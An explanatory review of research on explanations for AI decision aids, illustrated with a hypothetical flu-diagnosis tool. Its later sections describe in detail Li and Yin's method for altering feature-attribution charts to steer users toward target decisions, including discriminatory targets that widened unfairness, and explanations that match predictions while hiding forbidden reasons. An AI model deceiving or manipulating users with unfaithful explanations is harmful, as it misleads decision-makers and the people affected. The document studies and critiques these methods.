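A doctor who already suspects flu because the patient is sneezing learns little from an explanation that ranks sneezing first. A designer can instead build the explanation around something the doctor has probably missed, such as a test result deep in the patient's record. The explanation can also include something the doctor can check, such as a source, a calculation or the tool's past accuracy with similar patients.

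### How much the prediction adds to the user's judgment

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ILIV-SHAP, a variant of SHAP. It divides among the features the benefit a user could get from the prediction beyond their own judgment, whereas ordinary SHAP divides the prediction itself.

The prediction's complementary value is what the rational decision-maker gains from adding the prediction *V* to people's unaided decisions *A*, or *R<sub>A,V</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*. To estimate it, Guo and colleagues train one statistical model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus *V*. They then compare the scores of the best choices under each model. The estimate depends on the type of model. When they used the same procedure to value the information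 in chest X-rays, three model types gave estimates from 0.076 to 0.108.

The complementary value is an average over all cases. For a single case with prediction *v*, the method considers all cases with that prediction. It then asks how much better the rational decision-maker would do on them after hearing that the prediction was *v′*:

$$I_v(v')=\mathbb{E}\Big[u\big(a^*(v',A),s\big)-u\big(a^*(A),s\big)\;\Big|\;V=v\Big]$$

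Here *s* is the true state, *u* the score, *a\**(*A*) the best action for someone who knows only people's decisions, and *a\**(*v′*, *A*) the best action for someone who also believes the prediction is *v′*. The gain is highest when *v′* is the true prediction, because a false one can only mislead. ILIV-SHAP then reveals the features one at a time, as SHAP does, but records changes in this gain instead of changes in the prediction:

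$$\phi_i^{\text{ILIV}}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big(I_{f(x)}\big(f(S\cup\{i\})\big)-I_{f(x)}\big(f(S)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the flu model gives a patient a 90% probability of flu because of sneezing and a test result. Of 100 past patients with the same prediction, 90 had flu. Without the tool, doctors diagnosed flu in 60 of the 100 and were right about 57. They ruled it out in the other 40 and were right about only 7, so they made 64 correct diagnoses in total. Suppose also that past data justify overruling a doctor's "no flu" only when the model's prediction is at least 65%.

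| Features revealed | Model's prediction | Best policy | Correct diagnoses (of 100) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Follow the doctor | 64 | 0 |
| Sneezing | 60% | Follow the doctor | 64 | 0 |
| Test result | 70% | Always diagnose flu | 90 | 26 |
| Both | 90% | Always diagnose flu | 90 | 26 |

The test result adds 26 correct diagnoses whether it is considered before or after sneezing, and sneezing adds none in either order. The ILIV-SHAP values are therefore 0.26 for the test result and 0 for sneezing. Ordinary SHAP would give +0.30 and +0.20, so a doctor would see two strong reasons for flu with no sign that one matters more.

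Sneezing gets zero credit here because a prediction of 60% is too low to justify overruling a doctor, not because doctors had already noticed it. A feature affects the gain only through the predictions it produces. If sneezing alone had produced 70% and the test result alone 60%, ILIV-SHAP would have highlighted the sneezing, even if every doctor had noticed it and none had read the test result. The method also averages over many people's decisions, so it doesn't adapt to what a particular doctor thinks.

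A designer can find out which facts doctors overlook by calculating how much each fact would add to their decisions, without going through the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues did this with an existing dataset in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's predictions, which suggests that people used this clue less than the AI did. Seeing the AI's predictions barely changed how much most clues could still have added to people's judgments. The predictions contained about 65% of the available information, people's own judgments about 15%, and their judgments after seeing the predictions only about 30%.

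### Testing ILIV-SHAP on house prices

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 421 people who estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses from six facts about each, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the facts, the year of remodeling and a rating of the materials and finish, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling the numbers.

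One AI model used all six facts, including two that participants could not interpret, while the other used only the remaining four. Noise in the first model's inputs kept the models about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The estimated complementary value was 4.6 percentage points of error for the first model and 2.0 for the second.

Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with SHAP values in dollars, or with SHAP values and ILIV-SHAP highlights. The highlights marked the facts that gave the model a significant amount of information that people lacked. The table shows the drop in participants' average error, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's help.

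| Display | Model with the two disguised facts | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The highlights reduced error by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = .002) or no explanation (p = .010) with the model that had information people lacked, and by about one point less than either with the other model. The paper doesn't test the second difference, but the same kind of test applied to its reported figures gives p ≈ .003 against no explanation and p ≈ .012 against SHAP, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. All these tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The evidence that highlights did harm with one model is nearly as strong as the evidence that they helped with the other. Averaged over both models, the three displays reduced error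 by almost the same amount.

The second model didn't use the disguised facts, so any highlights fell on facts such as the year of construction, which participants had already taken into account. The highlights may have done harm by leading participants to believe that these facts contained new information and count them twice. A designer should therefore estimate a model's complementary value before adding highlights, and leave them out if that value is low.

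Complementary value alone did not predict which model would help more. The paper reports greater improvement with the model that had more complementary value, but the difference was small (6.24 against 5.96 points) and not significant (p = .555). Without the highlights, the other model led to slightly more improvement. A high complementary value shows that people could gain from a prediction, but they may not know how to use it.

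Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they created the complementary information by disguising two facts. A hospital's model may have no such advantage over its doctors. The experiment also measured error, not trust. Lower error could mean that participants used the AI's predictions more selectively, or only that they moved closer to the predictions in general. The second explanation looks less likely, since highlights did not bring final estimates closer, on average, to the better-informed model's predictions. But the experiment did not check whether participants relied less on predictions far from the true price.

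### Keeping the reasons users consider relevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, used nearly the opposite rule and emphasized the reasons that users would themselves consider relevant. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right about 85% of the time. LIME picked the ten most influential words in each review and highlighted them in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if they pointed to a negative one. The researchers then filtered these highlights:

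1. People looked at ten sample reviews and indicated which words mattered for judging them.
2. A simple statistical model learned from these choices to predict whether a person would find any given word relevant.
3. For each new review, the software grayed out the highlighted words that it predicted the person would find irrelevant.

In the first study, 118 people saw either ordinary highlights or highlights filtered by their own choices. Filtering had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .09) or on how often people followed wrong predictions (p = .06). People who had to name relevant words themselves seemed to do worst. They named only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, and the software grayed out useful words such as "best". People who agreed or disagreed with the model's highlights approved about 52 words.

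The second study, with 161 people, used a single filter based on the majority view of earlier participants. Half of the participants saw random samples of reviews. In each sample, the model was wrong about half of the reviews. The first column and *d′* are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Highlights | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
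| All ten words | 93.6% | 44.4% | 74.6% | 1.66 |
| Irrelevant words grayed out | 95.1% | 31.5% | 81.8% | 2.14 |

People followed fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones. But the other half of the participants, who saw the 20 reviews from the first study, showed no significant improvement and, if anything, did worse. The benefit may depend heavily on which cases people see.

The study also doesn't show how much the remaining highlights helped, because it had no group that saw predictions without highlights. Most people can judge a film review without an AI, so someone who ignored the model and read carefully would agree with most of its right predictions and few of its wrong ones. Graying out words may have helped by making the highlights less distracting, in which case removing all the highlights might have worked even better.

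Lai and colleagues suggest another reason for the improvement. The filter raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5% when the model was wrong, but hardly changed it when the model was right (77.7% and 79.2%). Mistaken predictions often depended on words such as "this" or "to", which have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. Graying out these words made it easier for users to see the words that contradicted the prediction.

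Filtering by what users find relevant can also hide a model's errors. Suppose the flu model relies on the brand of the thermometer. Doctors would consider the brand irrelevant, so the filter would delete it and leave a chart with only sneezing and headache. The filter would remove more of a model's real reasons the worse they were, so a bad model's chart could look as sensible as a good one's. In the husky experiment, deleting the snow from the explanation would have removed the clue that revealed the model's flaw.

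Graying out a feature is safer than deleting it, because the doctor can still see that the model used it. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that changing an explanation can make it less faithful to the model, and suggest keeping the original and adding emphasis. They also describe using the same kind of user input to highlight features that users find abnormal instead. The flu tool could then warn the doctor that one of the model's main reasons was the thermometer's brand. Before adding such a warning, the designer should check past cases to see whether the tool was wrong more often when its main reasons were ones doctors consider irrelevant.

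Participants in both studies said they understood the model better with filtered highlights, although these emphasized only part of what had influenced it. In the first study, participants also found the AI more useful, though their decisions were no better. Participants in the second study, who had not supplied the choices themselves, did not find it more useful, so the effect in the first study probably came from having some control over the display.

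### Sources and contradictions

If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help mainly by letting people verify an answer, explanations should include content that users can check. In written advice from a language model, the most familiar example is a link to a source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with advice from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The advice came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The discrimination scores (*d′*) are calculated from the average agreement rates.

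| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Without sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people still did only slightly better than chance.

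One reason is that most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time without sources, 24.2% when they had sources but didn't click, and 37.0% when they did click. People chose whether to click, so the last figure may partly reflect that those who clicked were more careful or doubtful to begin with. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They checked sources about 64% of the time when they had them, compared with 26% in the experiment. A designer who tests links only while watching users may therefore overestimate how much the links help.

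Links can also create unwarranted trust. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although fewer followed the AI. Some participants wrote that they found answers more credible just because they came with sources. The links in this experiment led to real pages with mostly accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links might do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

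The best display depends on the tool's accuracy. At the rates in the table, users of a tool that is right 80% of the time would make about 69 correct decisions in 100 with both an explanation and sources, and 65 with sources alone. Sources alone would do less harm only if following wrong advice were at least three times as bad as rejecting right advice.

Contradictions inside an explanation also gave people something to check. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation had a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = .002), compared with about 73% when there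 was no explanation.

This evidence is weaker than the results for sources because Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions experimentally. The contradictions arose by accident in the explanations for three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to have a language model polish the flu tool's explanations, since polishing might remove contradictions that would have warned the doctor. About seven in ten people still accepted answers whose explanations contradicted them, so Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions. They did not test this, and it wouldn't help with wrong answers that have consistent explanations, which were most of the wrong answers in their study.

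### Linking claims to the analysis behind them

A web source can't confirm a number that an AI has calculated from private data. For example, a chatbot might tell an online shop that 31.3% of its mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts. Chatbots often offer the code behind such a figure, but many users can't read code, and the calculation may be spread over several snippets.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that links each claim in its answer to the steps that produced it. The chatbot works through a table in which each row is a group of visits, such as those by South African mobile users, and each column is a calculation. Each cell stores a result and the steps that led to it. When the chatbot writes its answer, it attaches each claim to one or more cells. A user who points at "31.3%"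 sees that the chatbot selected mobile visits from South Africa, calculated that 67.3% of them included adding an item to the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

These steps record the calculation itself, whereas most explanations from language models are written afterwards. The steps can also expose a mistake. For example, if a claim concerns customers aged 45 to 70 but no step selects customers by age, the figure is for all customers. In the flu tool, a claim such as "most similar patients had flu" could open a panel showing which patients the tool counted and how many of them had flu.

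Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people who worked in data analysis and had used chatbots. Participants rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), with no explanation, with code, or with the linked steps. All ten claims were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Shown with the claims | First experiment, correct claims | Second experiment, correct claims | Second experiment, wrong claims |
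|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The first experiment can't show whether the steps help people tell right claims from wrong ones. Code raised the ratings almost as much as the linked steps did, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at coding or had no experience. So some of the increase may have come from the presence of supporting material rather than its content.

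In the second experiment, the display marked wrong claims and the conflicting figures in red, so participants didn't have to find the mistakes themselves. The maze study gave similar help by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. A version without the red marks would have shown how much the steps help on their own. The code had no such marks, yet people who saw it rated wrong claims 2.4 points lower than correct ones. This is better evidence than the result for the marked steps that people can use checkable content to find mistakes.

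The red marks in the experiment were also always right, but in real use a second AI would have to find the errors. If it missed one, it would mark the claim as correct and make the mistake more convincing. Law and colleagues note that they measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether participants made better decisions.

### Citing evidence from the case itself

An explanation can also refer to facts already in front of the user. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents, then chose a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose the AI's answer.

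The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as rated by a language model. The team's choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how similar its wording was to the question's (66%). Evidence grounding, meaning that the explanation tied its answer to specific clues in the question, was the only feature among the six best predictors of both the AI's correctness and the team's choice.

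In one round, one agent agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second agent's citation more because it came from the question itself. The team switched and was right. If they had gone by the confidence scores, they would have kept their wrong answer. In general, when people and AI disagreed, using these scores to choose the right answer was little better than chance.

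For the flu tool, grounding would mean replacing "the symptoms are typical of flu" with "the nurse recorded a temperature of 39.2 on Tuesday". The doctor can look this up, but grounding only helps if the doctor also considers whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. Si and colleagues' participants found wrong explanations especially convincing when they quoted Wikipedia, and the trivia players also favored quotations. Merely requiring every explanation to contain a quotation may therefore make wrong advice more persuasive.

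The tournament doesn't show whether grounding improves decisions, because the researchers did not vary it. The 12% increase in appropriate switching that they associate with grounded explanations may be partly due to easier questions or better agents. Teams also gave an explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge.

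### The tool's record on similar cases

A doctor can check a temperature quoted in an AI's explanation but may still not know whether to believe the diagnosis. The designer can provide more direct evidence by showing how often the tool was right about similar patients. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) describe a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Describing how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, which the researchers call the most common approach in practice, did not.

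A local record of how often the model was right about similar past cases can warn users about confident mistakes, which wording matched to the model's confidence can't do. Suppose the flu tool is right about 80% of patients overall and gives a new patient, who has a weakened immune system, a 95% probability of flu. If it was right about only 12 of the 20 most similar past patients, the doctor has a reason to order a test despite the high confidence. The overall figure of 80% wouldn't help the doctor distinguish this patient from others, because it's the same for everyone.

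Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues infer that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. A simpler interpretation is that people can act on a system's track record without understanding how it works, just as a patient can choose a surgeon by past results. Either way, a designer who judged the display by asking users how well they understood the tool would have missed its benefit.

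The local record depends on how the designer chooses similar cases. If the tool was right for 12 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If it was right for 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, but the additional patients will be less like the current one. If the designer measures similarity by age and temperature when the tool's mistakes depend on immune function, the record will look close to the overall average and hide the effect of immune function.

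To choose the similarity measure and the number of patients, the designer can calculate the local record for each past patient, leaving out that patient's own result. The designer can then compare recommendations that had the same confidence but different local records. If the recommendations with poor local records were wrong more often, the display would give doctors information that the confidence score lacks.

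## Adapting explanations to a prediction of the user's response

Two doctors can react differently to the same record of the flu tool's past accuracy if one already follows the tool without question and the other stopped reading its advice after a run of mistakes. If the designer can predict how each doctor will respond, the tool can adapt what it shows them. It can use the prediction to choose whether to show a doctor reasons for the diagnosis, reasons against it or no explanation. An algorithm can also use the prediction to rewrite the explanation until the doctor is likely to make a particular decision. Rewriting is much more questionable, because the result may no longer describe the model.

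### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a simple rule for choosing explanations. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. After a rating below 5, the next advice came with a one-sided explanation of three or four sentences. After a rating above 8, it came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. For ratings from 5 to 8, participants saw only the advice and the AI's confidence.

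Lay participants answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose from four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Each participant worked through 30 cases, and each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Participants gave their own answer first, and Srinivasan and Thomason analyzed the cases in which it differed from the AI's.

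When the tool did not adapt, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The table shows how much adapting the explanation changed the results when trust was low or high. The ranges cover lay people using each version of the AI and doctors using the calibrated version.

| | Reasons for the advice, trust below 5 | Reasons for doubt, trust above 8 |
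|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Overreliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Sum of the two rates | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The sum of the two rates is the most informative measure here. It equals one minus the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, so it falls only if they get better at telling the two apart.

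Showing the same kind of explanation in every case worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate, and always showing reasons for doubt did harm when trust was high and the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop believing them.

Explanations can change trust, which weakens the comparisons at low and high trust because the low-trust moments in one group may involve different people and cases from those in another. But the group that received both kinds of explanation, each at the appropriate level of trust, had the highest accuracy across all disagreements on both tasks.

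Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation. In a separate test with the science questions, a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers tried a message that the AI was "thinking", although it was doing no further reasoning. The message did not help, and a real tool should not make such a false claim.

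The rule also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each science question ten times, and its most frequent answer became the advice. At moments of low or high trust, adapting the explanation raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. The gap between how often users accepted right and wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. The reasons for doubt came from attempts that had reached the other answer, so they could appear only when the model's answers had differed. Their appearance was therefore itself a sign of doubt, as with Bansal and colleagues' adaptive highlights.

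### When low trust is deserved

The rule treats low trust as a problem even when it is warranted. Suppose an update makes the flu tool less accurate. Doctors notice the mistakes, and their trust drops from 7 to 4. The tool then adds arguments for its diagnoses, which pushes reliance back up when it should fall. If a designer made the model worse on purpose to test whether trust is warranted, the adaptation would hide part of the effect.

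This is a practical concern, because supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI. That AI was right 64% of the time, while lay participants were right 67% of the time on their own, so low trust in it was reasonable. The explanations still improved decisions, presumably because they helped participants recognize when the AI was right. With less informative explanations, the same rule could reduce distrust that was justified. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's actual accuracy instead of using fixed cutoffs. The flu tool would then show supporting explanations only to doctors who trust it less than its recent accuracy justifies.

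A tool also needs some way to know how much its user trusts it. Doctors are unlikely to rate their trust after every patient, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the history of each session. One of their estimates is a running average:

$$\tau_t=r\,(2a_t-1)+(1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the AI was right in case *t* and 0 if it was wrong, *r* sets how quickly old cases lose weight, and τ starts at zero. With *r* = 0.3, two right answers raise τ to 0.51, and a mistake then lowers it to about 0.06.

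None of the five methods tested for estimating users' trust worked well. On new sessions, their estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.25 to 0.51. The F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every low-trust moment without false alarms, was at most 0.50 for low trust and lower for high trust. All five methods also require immediate feedback on whether the AI was right, which a doctor may not get for days. The reported benefits therefore show what a tool could do with accurate estimates of the user's trust, which current methods can't reliably provide.

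### Learning which help to offer

Instead of writing a rule, a designer can learn one from records of how people responded to different kinds of help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an exercise-choice task similar to the one in their study of contrastive explanations. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person better. For each question, the system could offer one of four kinds of help:

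- nothing
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

The system based its choice on the participant's situation, or state. The state recorded what the question was about (such as safety or the person's goal), whether the AI was right, how well the participant had done on similar questions, and how much they knew at the start. It also included a personality trait called need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Together, these factors gave 64 possible states.

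The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received help chosen largely at random. They then used Q-learning to estimate the value *Q* of each kind of help *a* in each state *s*:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)$$

The reward *r* could be a correct decision now, a correct answer later without help, or a mixture of the two. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, *s′* is the next state, and γ weights future rewards. When the goal was immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ to zero. *Q* then approximates the average accuracy of people who got a given type of help in a given state, and the system offers the type with the highest average for the current state.

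In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants with this accuracy policy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI. Policies that aimed to teach people the task were less successful. People with a low need for cognition learned more with one of these than with the accuracy policy in the first experiment, but not in the second.

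However, Buçinca and colleagues gave the system the true answer as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The accuracy policy worked mainly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. A system with this information could correct its advice instead, as could the maze AI whose path turned blue at a mistake.

The benefit may be much smaller if the tool can use only its own confidence. Suppose doctors assess 75% of patients correctly on their own. With the flu tool's advice, they assess 95% of patients correctly when the tool is right and 30% when it is wrong. The tool is right for 80 of 100 patients, and 16 of its 20 mistakes are among the 50 patients for whom its confidence is low.

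| When the tool gives advice | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Always | 82.0 |
| Only when its confidence is high | 82.4 |
| Only when it is right | 91.0 |

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a low need for cognition clicked the button for help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with a high need for cognition. When help was optional, the first group therefore usually went without it.

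### Rewriting the attributions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, went further and changed the numbers in the explanation. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect decisions from people who see a case, the AI's advice and a chart of feature attributions. Some charts come from LIME or SHAP, and others have randomly hidden or exaggerated bars, so that the data include reactions to many different charts.
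2. Train a small neural network to predict each decision. Its inputs are the features, the advice, the attributions, and each feature multiplied by its attribution.
3. For a new case, choose a target decision. Keep the network fixed and change the attributions until it predicts that decision.

Let *x* be the case, *m* the AI's advice (+1 or −1), φ the attributions and *ŷ* the target. If *h* is the network's estimate of the probability that the user will choose *ŷ*, the method looks for

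$$\phi'=\arg\min_{\phi}\;-\log h(\hat y\mid x,m,\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\Big)=m$$

The constraint means that the bars must still add up to a total that supports the AI's advice. Li and Yin approximate the solution by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each attribution a little in the direction that makes the target more likely:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_{\phi}\big[-\log h(\hat y\mid x,m,\phi)+\lambda\,C(\phi,m)\big]$$

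The step size is η. The penalty *C*, with weight λ, is 0 if the total has the right sign and 1 if it doesn't. This jump gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so a designer would need a smooth version of the penalty or a final check of the total. The procedure stops after 100 steps, or sooner if the first term falls below 0.1, a predicted probability of about 90%.

For the flu patient, suppose the network has learned that a doctor accepts the diagnosis with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), where

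$$s=0.5+4\,\phi_{\text{sneezing}}+\phi_{\text{headache}}+2\,\phi_{\text{no fatigue}}$$

The real SHAP values give *s* = 1.15 and a 76% chance that the doctor accepts the diagnosis. Suppose the target is for the doctor to reject it. The slope for sneezing is 0.76 × 4 = 3.04, so a step of size 0.02 lowers its bar by 0.06. The table shows the chart after this step and another chart that also satisfies the constraint.

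| Chart | Sneezing | Headache | No fatigue | Total | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.21 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.16 | 76% |
| After one step | +0.15 | +0.07 | −0.17 | +0.05 | 70% |
| Also allowed | −0.29 | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.01 | 34% |

The last chart shows sneezing as evidence against flu, although sneezing is the model's strongest evidence for flu. The constraint allows this because the total is still positive.

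Li and Yin's procedure starts from random numbers between −1 and 1 rather than the real attributions, and averages the results of five runs. It never queries the AI model, so although the final chart's total must agree with the advice, the chart need not reflect how the model made its prediction.

### Choosing the target without knowing the truth

To help users, the designer needs a target that is right more often than the AI's advice. Li and Yin obtained one by combining the AI's prediction with a decision a person made without help. They compared several ways of combining the two and chose one that accounts for the typical errors of each, because its answers were generally more accurate than those of people or the AI alone.

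The principle works as follows for the flu patient. The model gives a 56% probability of flu, but a doctor working alone decides that it isn't flu. Suppose doctors miss 30% of flu cases and correctly rule out flu in 80% of patients without it. The combined probability of flu is

$$\frac{0.56\times0.30}{0.56\times0.30+0.44\times0.80}\approx0.32$$

The target is therefore "no flu", and the algorithm would look for a chart that makes the doctor reject the tool's advice.

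Li and Yin tested the method on four tasks. In the table, the behavior network's accuracy is the share of people's decisions that it predicted correctly. The last column shows whether charts with these targets led to more accurate decisions than LIME or SHAP charts did.

| Task | AI's accuracy | People in training data | Behavior network's accuracy | Decisions with altered charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
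| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 78 | 74% | More accurate |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | 62% | 80 | 79% | More accurate |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 65% | More accurate |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 76% | No clear difference |

In the toxicity task, people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary charts, which left little room for improvement. The behavior network's accuracy is hard to interpret without a simpler rule for comparison. If people follow the AI's advice 75% of the time, a rule that always predicts "follows the advice" is right 75% of the time without using the explanations. The altered charts changed people's decisions, which is better evidence that the networks had learned something about explanations.

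Li and Yin then used the same algorithm with harmful targets. In the income task, for example, the target was "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not" for white ones. To measure unfairness, they compared false positive and false negative rates between groups. The altered charts significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the bias task. The evidence was weaker in the toxicity task (p < .1).

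Participants did not rate the altered charts as significantly less transparent, useful or understandable than LIME or SHAP charts, whichever way the altered charts steered them. They also reported about as much trust in the AI. Each person saw only one kind of chart, so they could not compare an altered chart with the original, and a doctor using the flu tool could not either. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) similarly found that over 200 users trusted misleading text explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations.

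### Why not state the better decision?

If combining the doctor's judgment with the model's gives a more accurate answer, the obvious approach is to show it. In the example above, the screen could read "Your assessment and the model's together suggest that this is not flu (68%)" instead of recommending flu while using the chart to steer the doctor toward "no flu". The doctor would then know what the tool recommends and could disagree with it. No group in Li and Yin's study saw the combined answer, so their results don't show that altering the chart works better than stating that answer.

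Berger and colleagues found that people often reject correct advice when it contradicts their first answer, so steering a doctor toward an answer might work where stating it openly fails. But the decision is usually left to a doctor because the doctor may have information the tool lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. To weigh that information against the model's reasons, the doctor needs to see the real reasons. If the doctor has nothing to add, the tool might as well make the decision openly.

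A designer may also withhold the answer so that users think for themselves. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text, and showed them only a list of things to look for, without a verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 of these decisions and trained a simulator to predict them. They then rewarded a language model for writing explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. LACIE's simulated listener played a similar role, but Shu and colleagues' simulator learned from real people's decisions.

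In a new experiment with 1,277 people, participants were right 63.8% of the time with these explanations and 50.2% with the text alone. Explanations trained on people's preferences, on the model's own accuracy or on decisions by a simulated reader did worse, and the best reached 55.2%. Unlike Li and Yin's targets, which could be anything, this reward favors only correct decisions. But it doesn't measure faithfulness, so an explanation with a false reason gets the same reward as one with a true reason if it leads to the right answer.

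The explanations left out the verdict but had begun to convey one through their choice of cues. One AI-written text in the study described its writer as "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation can call this phrase neatly balanced, which suggests an AI, or informal and emotional, which suggests a person. After training, 81.4% of explanations for AI-written texts pointed to features associated with AI, compared with under 40% for the other methods.

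An explicit verdict might have helped more. When Shu and colleagues replaced the human participant with a language model that saw the texts and the original, untrained explanations, the model was right 76.4% of the time. People who adopted its answers would have done considerably better than those who saw the trained explanations. But they would not have been judging for themselves, and the experiment did not test whether people would accept such a verdict.

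### Explanations that match the predictions but hide the reasons

Requiring the altered explanation to be faithful could remedy the problem with Li and Yin's method, but this would take a stricter measure than the common one of how often an explanation gives the same prediction as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match every prediction and still mislead. For example, if a model decides by a forbidden feature and an acceptable feature always has the same value, an explanation that mentions only the acceptable feature will match the model's prediction in every case.

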